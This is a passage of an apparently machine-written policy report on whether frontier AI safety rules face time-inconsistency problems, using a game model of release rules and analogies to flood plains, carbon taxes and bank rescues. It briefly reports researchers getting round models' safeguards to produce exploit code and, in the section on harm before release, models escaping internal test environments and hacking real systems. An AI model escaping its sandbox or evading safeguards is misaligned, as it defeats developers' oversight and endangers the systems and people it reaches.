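# Whether frontier AI safety regulation has the structure of a time-inconsistency problem

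## What makes a policy time-inconsistent

A policy is time-inconsistent when the plan that is best on the day a government announces it is no longer best when the government must carry it out, even though the government's aims and information have not changed. The best plan changes because people have acted in the meantime and cannot undo what they did. If they expected the reversal, they acted on that expectation too, and the policy failed before it took effect. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the idea its modern form, and economists have since applied it to inflation, taxes, public debt and disaster relief.

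Frontier AI safety rules legally require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test, safeguard, report on or withhold those models because of severe risks. Governments usually announce such rules well before they can enforce them, and developers keep spending heavily in the meantime. It is unclear whether a government that sincerely wanted a rule would still want to enforce it after developers have spent that money, and whether the rule would have any effect if developers expected that it would not. The economics of time inconsistency is well established, but no published work appears to apply the full argument to frontier AI, and how well it fits AI rules is an open question.

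### Houses on a flood plain, and patents

Suppose a river floods a stretch of land so often that, with all costs counted, nobody should live there. The best outcome is for the land to stay empty. But if people do build houses there, the best remaining option is to build dams and levees, even though they are expensive. The government announces that it will build none. A family thinking of moving in can ignore the announcement, because it knows the government will protect the houses once the family and its neighbours have built them. The families therefore build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams and levees.

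The problem arises even though nobody lies or changes their mind. The government ranks an empty plain first, houses with levees second and houses without levees last. Households rank a protected house first, living elsewhere second and an unprotected house last. Once houses are there, the government can get only its second-best or its worst outcome, so it builds levees. Households foresee this and build, because they prefer a protected house to living elsewhere. The government ends up with its second choice although it could have had its first. Kydland and Prescott note that a law against building on the plain would prevent this. Such a law restricts the early choice directly, so it works whatever people believe about levees.

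*Rules vs. Discretion* (Buol and Vaughan, 2003) gives a similar example, with disaster relief in place of levees. Policymakers promise not to offer bailouts, but when televised flooding causes a public outcry, they compensate the victims in full. The outcry is not essential to the problem, because a government under no public pressure would still find the levees worth building.

Patent policy has the same structure. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly so that they will invest in research. Once the invention exists, the monopoly only keeps the price up, and it would be more efficient to let everyone use the invention. A government that decided each case afresh would therefore void every patent, and inventors would stop investing. Hardly anyone proposes voiding patents this way. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the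 loss to consumers, and assume that the government will honour the term.

People build too much on the flood plain because they expect leniency, while inventors invest too little because they expect to lose their returns. An AI developer who bets that a safety rule will be weakened by the time it constrains them is in the same position as the people who build on the flood plain.

The inflation example made the argument famous. Employers and workers agree on wages before they know what inflation will be, and unemployment falls below its normal level only when inflation turns out higher than they expected. Suppose the authorities want both stable prices and lower unemployment. If they promise zero inflation and people believe them, they are tempted to create a little surprise inflation, because it would add some jobs. People know this, so they expect inflation and build it into wages. Inflation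 settles at a level so high that the authorities no longer gain from raising it further. Unemployment is then the same as it would have been with stable prices, but inflation is high. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott’s Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper to their Nobel prize, the central bank reforms that many countries undertook from the early 1990s grew out of this research.

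### The term a later government leaves out

The general argument needs only two periods. Write π₁ and π₂ for the government's policy in each period, and x₁ and x₂ for what firms or households choose in each. Everyone agrees on a measure of how well things turn out, the social objective:

S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂)

Private choices follow from policy:

x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂)

x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂)

π₂ appears in the first of these because firms take the later policy into account when they make their early choice. Strictly, x₁ depends on the policy firms expect, but in a model without uncertainty their expectations are correct.

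Now let a government choose π₂ when period two arrives. The early choice x₁ is history, so the government adjusts π₂ until no small change would improve S:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0

Each fraction stands for how much the quantity on top moves when the quantity below moves slightly. A government that fixes π₂ in period one, and cannot go back on it, has one more effect to count:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

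The later government leaves out the last product. In the flood plain example, ∂X₁/∂π₂ is the number of extra houses built because people expect levees, and the square bracket is the effect of an extra house on society's welfare, both directly and through later choices. By period two the houses are already built and no decision about levees can change their number, so the later government makes no mistake in ignoring the term.

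Leaving this term out does no harm if ∂X₁/∂π₂ is zero, meaning that the expected policy doesn't affect what people do early on, or if the square bracket is zero, meaning that a small change in the early choice leaves society no better or worse off. Otherwise, the policy that looks best in period two differs from the one that was best to promise.

It would be easy to take this for a story about short-sighted politicians. Kydland and Prescott rule that out: the later policymaker weighs the entire future correctly, and the failure "is not due to myopia". The trouble is that nothing makes a policymaker in period two care about the effect that expectations of period-two policy had on period one. Nor do they want to take discretion away because policymakers are "stupid or evil". (Their vocabulary can trip a reader up. They call the period-by-period policy "consistent", and it is the worse one.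 Buol and Vaughan use the words the other way round and call the bailout time-inconsistent.)

They also assume an agreed objective that stays fixed. Earlier work studied planners who abandon their plans because their tastes change over time. In the modern argument, as Chari (1988) points out in *Time Consistency and Optimal Policy Design*, tastes stay the same and the problem arises because there is more than one decision maker. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds the apparent harmony "somewhat illusory" because private interests are similar but not identical. Each household would like society never to have to pay for levees, but would also like its own house protected at the taxpayers' expense. The assumption therefore requires only that the government pursue the same measure of everyone's welfare at both dates. Private actors can pursue their own interests,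 so the argument still holds if a developer cares only about profit.

The formal version has drawn objections. *Optimal Government Policy* (1991), a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, restates the equations and rejects them, arguing that only the expectation of a period-two policy, not the policy itself, can affect period one. On this view, the two conditions describe different economies, one where the government has bound itself and one where it has not, and each policy is optimal in its own economy. *The source of time inconsistency in optimal plans* (Encarnacion, 1993) also holds that the original demonstration is invalid, but accepts its conclusion because the later problem always drops some condition that the earlier one contained.

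The objection is right about causation, but reading π₂ in the firms' early choice as expected policy fixes the problem. If the government has bound itself, firms expect it to do what it promised. Otherwise they expect it to do whatever it will want to do when the time comes. Whether to call that one economy or two seems mostly a matter of labels, because the river and the people are the same and, by the thesis's own ranking, the government is better off when it can bind itself. The objection shows how much depends on that ability.

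### Five conditions

This report calls a rule time-inconsistent if it meets the five conditions below. The economists state parts of these conditions in different places, so the grouping is this report's own, as is the wording about firms and rules, which adapts their argument to regulation.

1. The government has the same objective at the announcement date, when it makes the rule public, and at the enforcement date, when it must apply the rule or relax it. A new government that won office promising to scrap the rule does not meet this condition. It would have scrapped the rule even if no firm had invested anything.

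2. Firms make choices that matter before the enforcement date, and base them on what they expect the government to do. The order of moves is crucial, as a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, *Time-Consistent Policy*, shows for wages: if the government carries out its policy before anyone sets a wage, the problem disappears. It also disappears if firms would have made the same choices whatever they expected.

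3. Those choices are costly to undo. Much of the cost is sunk investment, meaning money that a firm cannot recover whatever the government later decides. In Chari's tax example a government is tempted to tax capital heavily because the factories already exist, whereas workers can cut their hours as soon as a tax on wages rises.

4. Given those choices, and with no new information, relaxing the rule is better by the government's own objective. Relaxing covers repeal, delay, weakening and quiet non-enforcement. The clause about information matters a great deal. Kydland and Prescott deal with uncertainty by letting the plan itself say what happens in each eventuality, so a government that loosens a rule on terms it laid down beforehand is still following its plan.

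5. The government cannot bind itself, and the result is worse by its own objective than if it could. The blog post Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* puts part of this as a later policymaker having both the means and the motive to renege. The damage can be large: in Chari's simplest model, people who foresee the tax on capital save nothing at all, and the whole burden falls on work.

Stokey requires only that expected policy shapes private decisions and that those decisions affect other people. That is enough in theory, where the modeller specifies the government's objective. The longer list is useful in real cases, where someone has to establish what the government wanted and what it knew. The first and fourth conditions on that list will be the hardest to check, because governments seldom say how much safety they would trade for growth and almost always cite new circumstances when they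 go back on a policy.

A policy is time-inconsistent only if all five conditions hold. A government may still drop a rule that meets only three or four of them, but the cause is different, and so is the remedy. The same test applies to older cases such as carbon taxes.

### What frontier AI safety rules ask for, and when

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union has its AI Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compares nine laws, bills, codes and voluntary schemes and finds four duties in all of them. A developer must write a safety framework that sets out severe risks and how it will handle them, publish the framework (often with redactions), assess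 a model's dangerous capabilities, and take steps to reduce the danger.

These duties fall mainly on the companies that build the largest models. The American bills typically identify them by the computing power used in training, together with the cost of that computing or the company's revenue. The EU sets lower thresholds and can also designate smaller models. The current American bills target extreme harms, meaning more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

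Most of this regulation is lighter than the word suggests. Under California's SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) attributes this choice to a shortage of evidence, which means that a government may entrench useless rules if it acts early or leave people exposed if it waits. Illinois also requires outside audits, but no state law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

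There is normally a gap between announcing a rule and enforcing it. The EU enacted the AI Act in mid-2024, and its duties on the most advanced models applied from 2 August 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission could enforce those duties, by investigating, ordering corrections and imposing fines, only from 2 August 2026. In California, a bill ordinarily takes effect the following January, and a faster start generally needs a two-thirds vote or some special route.

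There are practical reasons for the wait. Companies need time to comply, and regulators need staff, procedures and technical standards. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes how its AI Office spent the intervening year in technical talks with developers while building the capacity to enforce. For another part of the Act, on high-risk uses of AI, the Commission proposed tying the start date to the readiness of standards and assessment bodies, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

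To address time inconsistency, Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only two years later, which would make it nearly impossible to act on momentary temptations. Their delay would apply to every change, including loosening. Delaying only the start of a safety rule gives firms time to invest, but it doesn't prevent such reversals, because the government also has time to reconsider and the legislature can usually amend the rule before it takes effect.

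How much that matters depends on the duty. A company can write and publish a safety framework fairly late and at modest cost, so it gains little by betting that the government will relax the requirement, and the government gains little by relaxing it. Both have more to gain when a duty could keep a finished model off the market, because by then the developer has already paid for the training and the benefits of release are near. The European Commission now has powers of that kind. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

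## A worked model of a rule on releasing frontier models

A government should be most tempted to relax a safety rule when the rule could keep a finished AI model off the market. A simple game, in which each player considers what the other will do before choosing, shows when that temptation defeats the rule. The game and its numbers were invented for this report as an illustration. The closest published precedent is Kleit's (1988) *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, which models standards that firms can meet cheaply if they start early but only at great expense if they start late.

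The game's rule is that nobody may release a frontier model without safeguards. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, proposes a similar rule in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants qualified outsiders to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. The US government already reviews some releases, but Conner (2026) noted in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that it had not published its review framework, so it was unclear which models were covered. The game instead assumes that everyone can read the rule in advance.

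### The order of play

1. The government announces the rule.
2. The developer decides whether to spend S on safeguards. (S is a cost here, not the social objective of the earlier equations.)
3. The developer spends K on training the model and cannot get the money back.
4. The government looks at the finished model and either applies the rule or relaxes it.

Releasing the model is worth V to society, compared with keeping it off the market. Releasing it without safeguards also does expected harm D, which is the size of the harm times its probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 3,000 counts as 30. If the developer skipped the safeguards at step 2, adding them at step 4 costs R. R is larger than S and covers both the extra work and the benefits society forgoes while it waits. The developer pays for training and safeguards, earns enough from a release to cover them, and bears none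 of the harm.

These quantities have rough counterparts in the industry. K is large and comes early. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that developing a leading model has a high one-time cost, while serving each additional user costs little. Its example, now dated, is GPT-4, which cost an estimated $40 million to train and a few cents per query to run.

Anthropic recently incurred something like S. It delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). No law required this, but the timing matches step 2. Anthropic has also incurred something like R. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company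 had paused the general release of new models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests.

### Working backwards

The way to solve such a game is to start with the last move. Suppose the developer has skipped the safeguards and the model is finished. The government has three options, and each leaves society with a different amount from that point on:

- let the model out as it is: V − D
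- hold it until the developer adds safeguards: V − R
- keep it off the market for good: 0

K appears in none of them because the money is gone whatever the government does. The government relaxes the rule if the first option is the best of the three, which requires D to be smaller than both V and R.

The developer works this out before training begins. If it expects the government to relax the rule, it skips the safeguards and saves S. If it expects enforcement, skipping them means either paying for late safeguards or losing all the revenue from the model, and spending S early is cheaper. (A developer that expected to bear some of the harm itself, through lawsuits for instance, might spend S without any rule. With a harm of 30 and safeguards costing 10, bearing anything over a third would be enough.)

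That leaves the announcement. With early safeguards, society ends up with V − K − S. Without them it ends up with V − K − D. The rule is therefore worth having only if D is greater than S. Together with the government's later choice, this gives the condition for time inconsistency:

S < D < min(V, R)

where min(V, R) is the smaller of V and R. If D is below this band, the government should not have made the rule. If D is above it, the government will enforce the rule without anything to bind it.

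Kleit's game leads to a similar result in a different way. A firm improves its product by an amount F early, at cost aF², and by a further amount H late, at cost bH², where b is generally larger than a. Society values each unit of improvement at v. An official who can reset the standard after seeing F will ask for late improvement up to the point where one more unit costs as much as it is worth, which is H = v/2b. This amount does not depend on F, so a firm that is certain the official will act this way does nothing early. K and V matter here because the AI developer, unlike Kleit's firm, has a valuable product that the government can hold back.

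### Five cases

Let V = 100, K = 40 and S = 10. A government that could bind itself to the rule would always get 100 − 40 − 10 = 50. The table shows what happens when it can't. The middle three columns give the value of each option once an unsafe model exists, and the last column gives what society ends up with after all costs, including training.

| Harm D | Late safeguards R | Let it out | Add safeguards late | Withhold | What the developer does | Final result |
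|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 95 | 50 | 0 | Skips safeguards | 55 |
| 30 | 50 | 70 | 50 | 0 | Skips safeguards | 30 |
| 70 | 90 | 30 | 10 | 0 | Skips safeguards | −10 |
| 120 | 50 | −20 | 50 | 0 | Pays 10 early | 50 |
| 30 | 25 | 70 | 75 | 0 | Pays 10 early | 50 |

When the harm is 5, the safeguards cost more than they save. The government does better without the rule, and if it made the rule by mistake, it should drop it.

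When the harm is 30, the government wants the rule but can't commit to enforcing it. Releasing the model without safeguards is worth 70, and waiting for late safeguards is worth only 50, so the government would allow the release. The developer therefore skips the early safeguards, and society ends up with 30 instead of 50. The training cost K doesn't cause this failure, since the government makes the same choice even if K is zero. The failure arises because the chance to add safeguards for 10 can't be recovered once the developer has missed it.

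The training cost does matter in the third case, where the harm is 70 and late safeguards cost 90. The government still allows the release, because releasing the model without safeguards yields 30, compared with 10 if it requires them and 0 if it withholds the model. But society has also spent 40 on training, so it ends up at −10, and the government would rather the developer had never trained the model. Similarly, a government may build levees to protect houses it never wanted built. If the developer could recover the 40, withholding the model would yield 40 and releasing it 30, so the rule would hold.

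If the harm is 120 instead, releasing the unsafe model is worse than never releasing it, so the government will hold it back until the safeguards are ready, or permanently if they prove impossible. This threat is believable without a constitution or independent agency to back it, so the developer spends 10 early and society gets its 50. Very large expected harm makes enforcement credible by itself, so the most dangerous technologies are not necessarily the hardest for a government to regulate consistently.

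The last row goes back to a harm of 30 but cuts the cost of late safeguards to 25. The government would now rather wait for them, which yields 75, than let the model be released as it is, which yields 70. The developer would therefore have to pay 25 for late safeguards, so it pays 10 for early ones instead. The rule works because late safeguards are available, even though nobody buys them.

### Late safeguards and high stakes

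Events in June 2026 suggest that some safeguards are easy to add late. On June 12 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement followed reports that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards and could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. It then added a classifier to block attempts at exploitation (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*), and the department lifted the controls on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

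The government held back finished, valuable models for eighteen days while the developer strengthened their safeguards. This fits the case where R is low. It is not a full test of the game, because the department had not announced such a rule beforehand and was using export law in a way that Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. Nobody could prepare for the rule or bet that the government wouldn't enforce it.

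Other safeguards may take far longer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks of advanced AI very small would take many years of slower development, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI (make it reliably pursue the aims people intend). Developers can add a filter on dangerous requests to a finished model, but correcting the model's dispositions might require training it again, in which case R includes much of K. If so, a release rule is more fragile for safeguards that developers have to build in during training than for those they can add afterwards.

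A more valuable model also widens the band. If late safeguards cost more than the whole model is worth, V sets the top of the band, so the effect is direct. If they cost less, R sets the top, and R rises with V because it includes the benefit lost during the delay. Suppose the extra work costs 10 and the delay wastes 40% of the model's value. Then R is 50 when V is 100, as in most of the cases above, and 90 when V is 200. With a harm of 70, the government would enforce the rule against the first model, because the harm is above the band, but not against the second, where the same harm falls inside it.

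V can include strategic as well as commercial value. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei wants slower development and stricter rules, but a government that takes this concern seriously will count a rival's gain as a drawback of withholding a model, which raises V.

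People at both ends of the debate about AI risk have reason to deny that release rules are time-inconsistent. Someone who expects catastrophe puts D far above V. It would be irrational for a government that believed those figures to allow the release, so a government that allowed it probably did not believe them. Someone who expects little harm puts D below S, and sees the later repeal of a rule as the correction of an error. Time inconsistency is a problem for people in between, who think the harm is well worth preventing in advance but would accept it rather than delay or lose a finished model.

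Strategic competition can put even a pessimist in that middle group. Lifland wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. But if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. Withholding a model would then risk losing to China, so it is no longer obvious that D exceeds V.

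### Where the game is too simple

**Known harm.** The model assumes that the government and the developer both know the harm, D, and that neither learns anything new before the last move. Real governments do learn. The Miami Herald cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. Fable 5 came out on June 9, and the Commerce Department restricted it three days later. According to S&P Global, a senior department official said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The government's estimate of the harm had apparently gone up, and changing policy for that reason isn't time-inconsistent.

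Learning about the harm can make a rule more credible. Suppose late safeguards cost 50, and the harm is equally likely to be 0 or 60. Tests on the finished model will show which. The average harm is 30, which was inside the band when everyone knew the harm in advance. But the government will now demand late safeguards if the tests show 60. A developer that skips the early safeguards has an even chance of paying 50, or 25 on average, so it prefers to pay 10 for the early ones.

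Testing can also make a rule less credible. Suppose the harm is 20 nine times out of ten and 1,020 the tenth time. The average is 120, well above the band. But if tests reveal the true harm, the government will relax the rule in the mild cases, because 20 is less than the 50 that late safeguards cost. The developer then skips early safeguards, because doing so carries only a one-in-ten chance of paying 50, an average cost of 5. Society gets 37 on average, instead of the 50 it would get with early safeguards. Catastrophic risk often has this shape, with a small chance of something terrible. If everybody expects the warning to come in time, such a risk does less to make a rule credible than its average suggests.

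**One developer.** Competition has opposing effects. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that a developer has a strong incentive to cut corners on testing and safety if doing so could put it in the lead. A developer that adopts safeguards early then loses its competitive position as well as S, so the government has to make a stronger threat to get it to adopt them.

But rivals also make it easier for the government to block a model. If another company already sells a safe model of similar ability, society loses only the difference between the two when the unsafe one is blocked. If that difference is 20 and the harm is 30, the government will block the unsafe model. If every leading developer is unprepared, society would lose the full 100 if the government blocked all their models, so it will let at least one through. A developer's best choice depends on what it expects its rivals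 to do, much as a household in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example relies on its neighbours to build there too.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) formally analyses two firms, one that develops a general-purpose model and another that fine-tunes it for a particular use and shares the profit. If the regulator sets only a low safety floor for the final product, the first firm may cut its spending on safety, and the product can end up less safe than with no regulation. If the regulator sets floors for both firms slightly above what they would have chosen, both can be better off and the product safer, because the rule commits each firm to do its part. This gives developers a reason to welcome a firm rule, but it does not show that the government would enforce one, because the analysis assumes that the floors are given and cannot be relaxed.

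In the game, the government decides only once, after the developer has finished its work, and has only three options. In reality, it can also allow a model to be released in stages. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. In the third case, the harm is 70 and late safeguards cost 90. If release to trusted customers alone brings 40 of the value and 5 of the harm, it is worth 35, compared with 30 for full release. The government will then allow only the limited release, and a developer that stands to lose most of its market has good reason to spend 10 on safeguards. The same option would not rescue the rule when the harm is 30, because full release is then worth 70.

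The government could also check earlier. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei's suggestion of blocking "the training or deployment" of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Before training starts, safeguards still cost 10, so a government facing a harm of 30 would credibly insist on them. But it would have to judge the dangers of a model that doesn't exist yet. A government that expects to face many more models may also enforce its rule on the first one to protect its reputation.

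In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model regulation as a long series of decisions made while the harm is unknown. A firm scales up a technology that may be good or bad and cannot scale it back down. Everyone learns about the technology both by using it more and by waiting. The regulator caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and moves the cap as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, within the class of firms they consider, this policy gives the best guaranteed result whatever the firm privately knows and however much it likes risk. It is also the only time-consistent policy with that guarantee. The cap is always at the level the regulator would itself choose given what it knows at that moment, so the regulator has no reason to abandon the cap later.

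This is the most encouraging theoretical result for anyone who wants AI rules that need no commitment, but it leaves out the choice that causes the problem in the game. The firm in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model decides only how fast to scale up, not whether to pay for safeguards while they are cheap. The technology can become safer over time, at a rate that depends on the date and on how far the firm has scaled up, but not on what the firm spends on safety. The model therefore doesn't cover a developer that could loosen the regulator's future cap by arriving unprepared. Koh and Sanguanmoo do note that a regulator may lose the incentive to follow through as the technology grows, which they list as one way a policy can become time-inconsistent.

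**Harm only after release.** The last simplification matters most, because without it very large harm no longer guarantees enforcement. A model can do damage while its developer is testing it or using it internally. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned that dangerous capabilities can appear undetected during development and that adversaries may steal a model. Johnson reports that in the summer of 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies turned out to have escaped internal test environments, in some cases hacking into real systems.

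Suppose expected harm is 120, with 50 from training and internal use and 70 from release. Early safeguards would prevent all of it. By the time the government decides about release, the first 50 is in the past, so it weighs only the remaining 70. If late safeguards cost 90, it allows the release, as in the third case. The developer foresees this and skips the early safeguards, and society ends up with 100 − 40 − 120 = −60. If internal use is still going on, the harm still to come would be a reason to order the developer to stop, but a rule that applies only to release gives the government no power to do so.

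## Relaxing a rule after firms have invested: carbon taxes and bank rescues

In the release game, a developer that pays for safeguards early gives the government no reason to drop the rule. Economists have studied two settings where investment does give the government a reason. It can gain by cutting a carbon tax after firms have responded to the tax by building clean power plants, and by rescuing banks after many of them have taken on the same risk. AI developers make both kinds of investment. They spend some money on safety because of the rules, and far more on the computing power to train and run their models.

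### A carbon tax once the wind farm is standing

Suppose a gas plant burns fuel worth 40 for each unit of electricity, while a wind farm costs 60 per unit over its life, nearly all of it for construction. (The figures here and in later examples are invented.) A carbon tax of 30 raises the cost of gas power to 70, which is also the market price as long as gas plants supply some of the electricity, so the wind farm is worth building. Once it is built, the government can abolish the tax, and the price falls to 40. The owner keeps the turbines running because they cost almost nothing to run. Households pay 30 less per unit, and the wind farm still replaces gas. But the owner loses 20 on every unit, so an investor who expects the tax to be abolished won't build the wind farm.

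Helm, Hepburn and Mash (2003), in *Credible carbon policy*, trace the problem to three causes: the government has several objectives, energy investments are irreversible, and the government is free to go back on its word. In a companion working paper, *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (2003), they name the other objectives as lower energy prices, redistribution and electoral success. (A wish for votes fits the definition of time inconsistency only if the government wanted them just as much when it announced the tax.)

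Each cause is necessary. If the owner could take down the turbines and recover the money, a tax cut would bring back gas power, and the government would have to choose between cheap power and clean power. If the government could not renege on the tax, investors would have no reason to fear a cut, which is why the working paper proposes giving control of the tax to an independent environmental policymaker.

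The need for several objectives is less obvious. Hirth (2009), in *Governance under Time Inconsistency and Limited Credibility*, sets out the formal model behind the argument. The government chooses a tax t to maximise

W = consumers' gains + v × tax revenue − damage from emissions

where v is the value of a euro in the treasury compared with a euro in a household's pocket. A government that can commit also counts the effect of the tax on the equipment firms choose, which is the term that a later government leaves out in Kydland and Prescott's argument. But if v is 1, the full effect of a small tax change on W turns out to be a fixed multiple of the effect that the later government sees. Both are therefore zero at the same tax, and the government has no reason to change its mind. The intuition is that a tax equal to the damage from each tonne makes firms weigh that damage correctly when they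 invest, and it remains the right charge afterwards.

If v is above 1 because other taxes are costly to collect, the government wants to raise the carbon tax after firms have invested, the opposite of the wind farm case. Firms can escape a higher tax by choosing cleaner equipment before they build, but not afterwards, so a later increase raises more money. Firms foresee this and invest too much in clean equipment.

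Hirth rejects the result that only revenue matters, because consumers' gains and emissions also respond differently to the tax once firms have built. They do, but the best tax still stays the same if the gains and losses from changing it shrink in the same proportion. Hirth's own model of the electricity market does produce a tax cut, but only if revenue matters little and a higher tax leads to more investment. With the type of production Hirth considers, the second condition holds when a 10% rise in the price of power reduces use by less than 10%, which seems to be the case in practice.

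The direction of the reversal therefore depends on what else the government wants. Hirth argues that governments dislike high energy prices because such prices hit poor families hardest and anger voters. In Germany in 2007, electricity prices soared after fuel costs rose and the EU introduced emissions trading, while the large power companies made record profits. The row over windfall profits influenced the trading scheme's later rules. Investors have to expect this kind of pressure, although the episode doesn't show that sunk investment caused it.

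### One-off and recurring safety costs

Safety duties raise no revenue apart from fines, so the motive for increasing a carbon tax after firms invest has no real counterpart in AI, though the motive for cutting it might. The rest of this part is this report's own application of Helm, Hepburn and Mash's argument to AI safety rules.

Some safety measures require one-off spending on research into safeguards, testing facilities, and security that stops thieves from copying a model. Others burden the developer again with each model, by delaying its release, using computing power for tests, or withholding capabilities from customers. Relaxing a rule can relieve only the recurring burdens, because the developer has already spent the one-off money.

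By themselves, sunk compliance costs make a rule easier to keep, and this can be true even of a rule the government should not have imposed. Suppose a duty costs developers 20 once and then 3 for each of ten models, 50 in all, and prevents harm of 4.5 per model, or 45 in all. The government should not have imposed it. But once developers have spent the 20, the duty prevents 4.5 of harm for every 3 it costs, so the government should keep it.

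The government has a reason to relax the duty only if the investment keeps protecting people afterwards, as the wind farm keeps replacing gas. Suppose the duty prevents 6 of harm per model, of which 4 comes from research and security that developers have already paid for and 2 from the tests and delays. The duty was worth imposing because it prevents 60 of harm at a cost of 50. But once the research and security are in place, each further round of tests and delays costs 3 and prevents only 2, so the government would rather end the duty.

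A government that foresaw this could order the research and security, get 40 of protection for 20, and have no rule left to relax. The carbon tax problem arises when a government can't specify the right investment and relies on the prospect of a later burden to get firms to make it. Much AI regulation works this way, because regulators leave developers to design their own safeguards.

It is uncertain how much protection would outlast the duty. Research findings would remain available. But a developer could switch off a filter on dangerous requests, or stop updating its security, as soon as the law lapsed, and would often save money by doing so. A wind farm's owner has no such reason to stop the turbines. If most of the protection depends on continued effort, the government would lose most of it by relaxing the duty, which gives it less reason to do so.

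Developers also differ from the owner of the wind farm, who loses income when the tax falls, because a developer usually saves money when a duty ends. The risk that the duty will end would deter a developer only from investments that pay off through the duty. Suppose a testing laboratory costs 20 and saves the developer 5 on each of eight models, compared with hiring outside testers. The laboratory saves 40 if the duty lasts and nothing if the government drops it immediately, so the developer will build it only if it thinks the duty has a better than even chance of lasting.

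Companies that sell testing, security and audits to developers most resemble the wind farm's owner. Illinois requires outside audits, and an audit firm has to hire and train people before it can do many audits. If it expects the requirement to lapse, it may stay small, and the state may then have too few auditors to enforce the law.

The next table sorts the main duties by the kind of cost they impose, based on what the laws require rather than on measured spending.

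| Duty | Kind of cost | What relaxation would save |
|---|---|---|
| Write a first safety framework | One-off | Almost nothing once it exists |
| Secure models against theft | Partly one-off | Upkeep and staff |
| Publish and update the framework | Recurring | A little staff time |
| Assess each model's dangerous capabilities | Recurring | Staff, computing power and some delay |
| Report serious incidents | Recurring | Staff time and embarrassment |
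| Delay, restrict or withdraw a model | Recurring | Sales and benefits to users |

Most current frontier duties impose small recurring costs. The exception is the last row, which reflects the European Commission's powers. Relaxing the other duties would save developers only some paperwork and testing, so a government has little reason to do it. The carbon tax mechanism would therefore matter mainly if governments adopted rules that routinely delayed models.

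### Banks that fail together

Developers spend much more on building models than on complying with safety rules, and for that larger investment, bank rescues are a closer precedent than carbon taxes. Bank regulators want banks to believe that they won't be rescued if they fail. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) shows why that threat is less credible when many banks fail at once, and why banks respond by making the same investments as each other.

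Their basic model has two banks, which lend either to the same industry or to different ones. If they lend to the same industry, they succeed or fail together; otherwise, they succeed or fail independently. Suppose each bank has a one-in-five chance of failing, and a bank that keeps operating is worth 60 if bankers run it but only 40 if outsiders do, because outsiders lack the bankers' skill.

If one bank fails, the survivor buys it for 40, the most an outsider would pay, and gains 20, so no rescue is needed. If both fail, no bank is left to buy them, and the regulator has to sell them to outsiders or bail them out. Selling destroys 20 of value per bank. A bailout gives up the 40 a sale would have raised, so the regulator has to find that money elsewhere at short notice. If raising it this way costs society an extra 20%, a bailout costs 8 per bank, less than the 20 lost in a sale, so the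 regulator bails both out.

The owners work this out when they decide where to lend. A bailed-out bank is worth 60 to its owners, if the state takes no shares. With loans in different industries, the possibilities are:

- both banks survive (64%): 60 each
- one survives and buys the other (32%): 80 for the survivor, nothing for the other's owners
- both fail and the regulator rescues them (4%): 60 each

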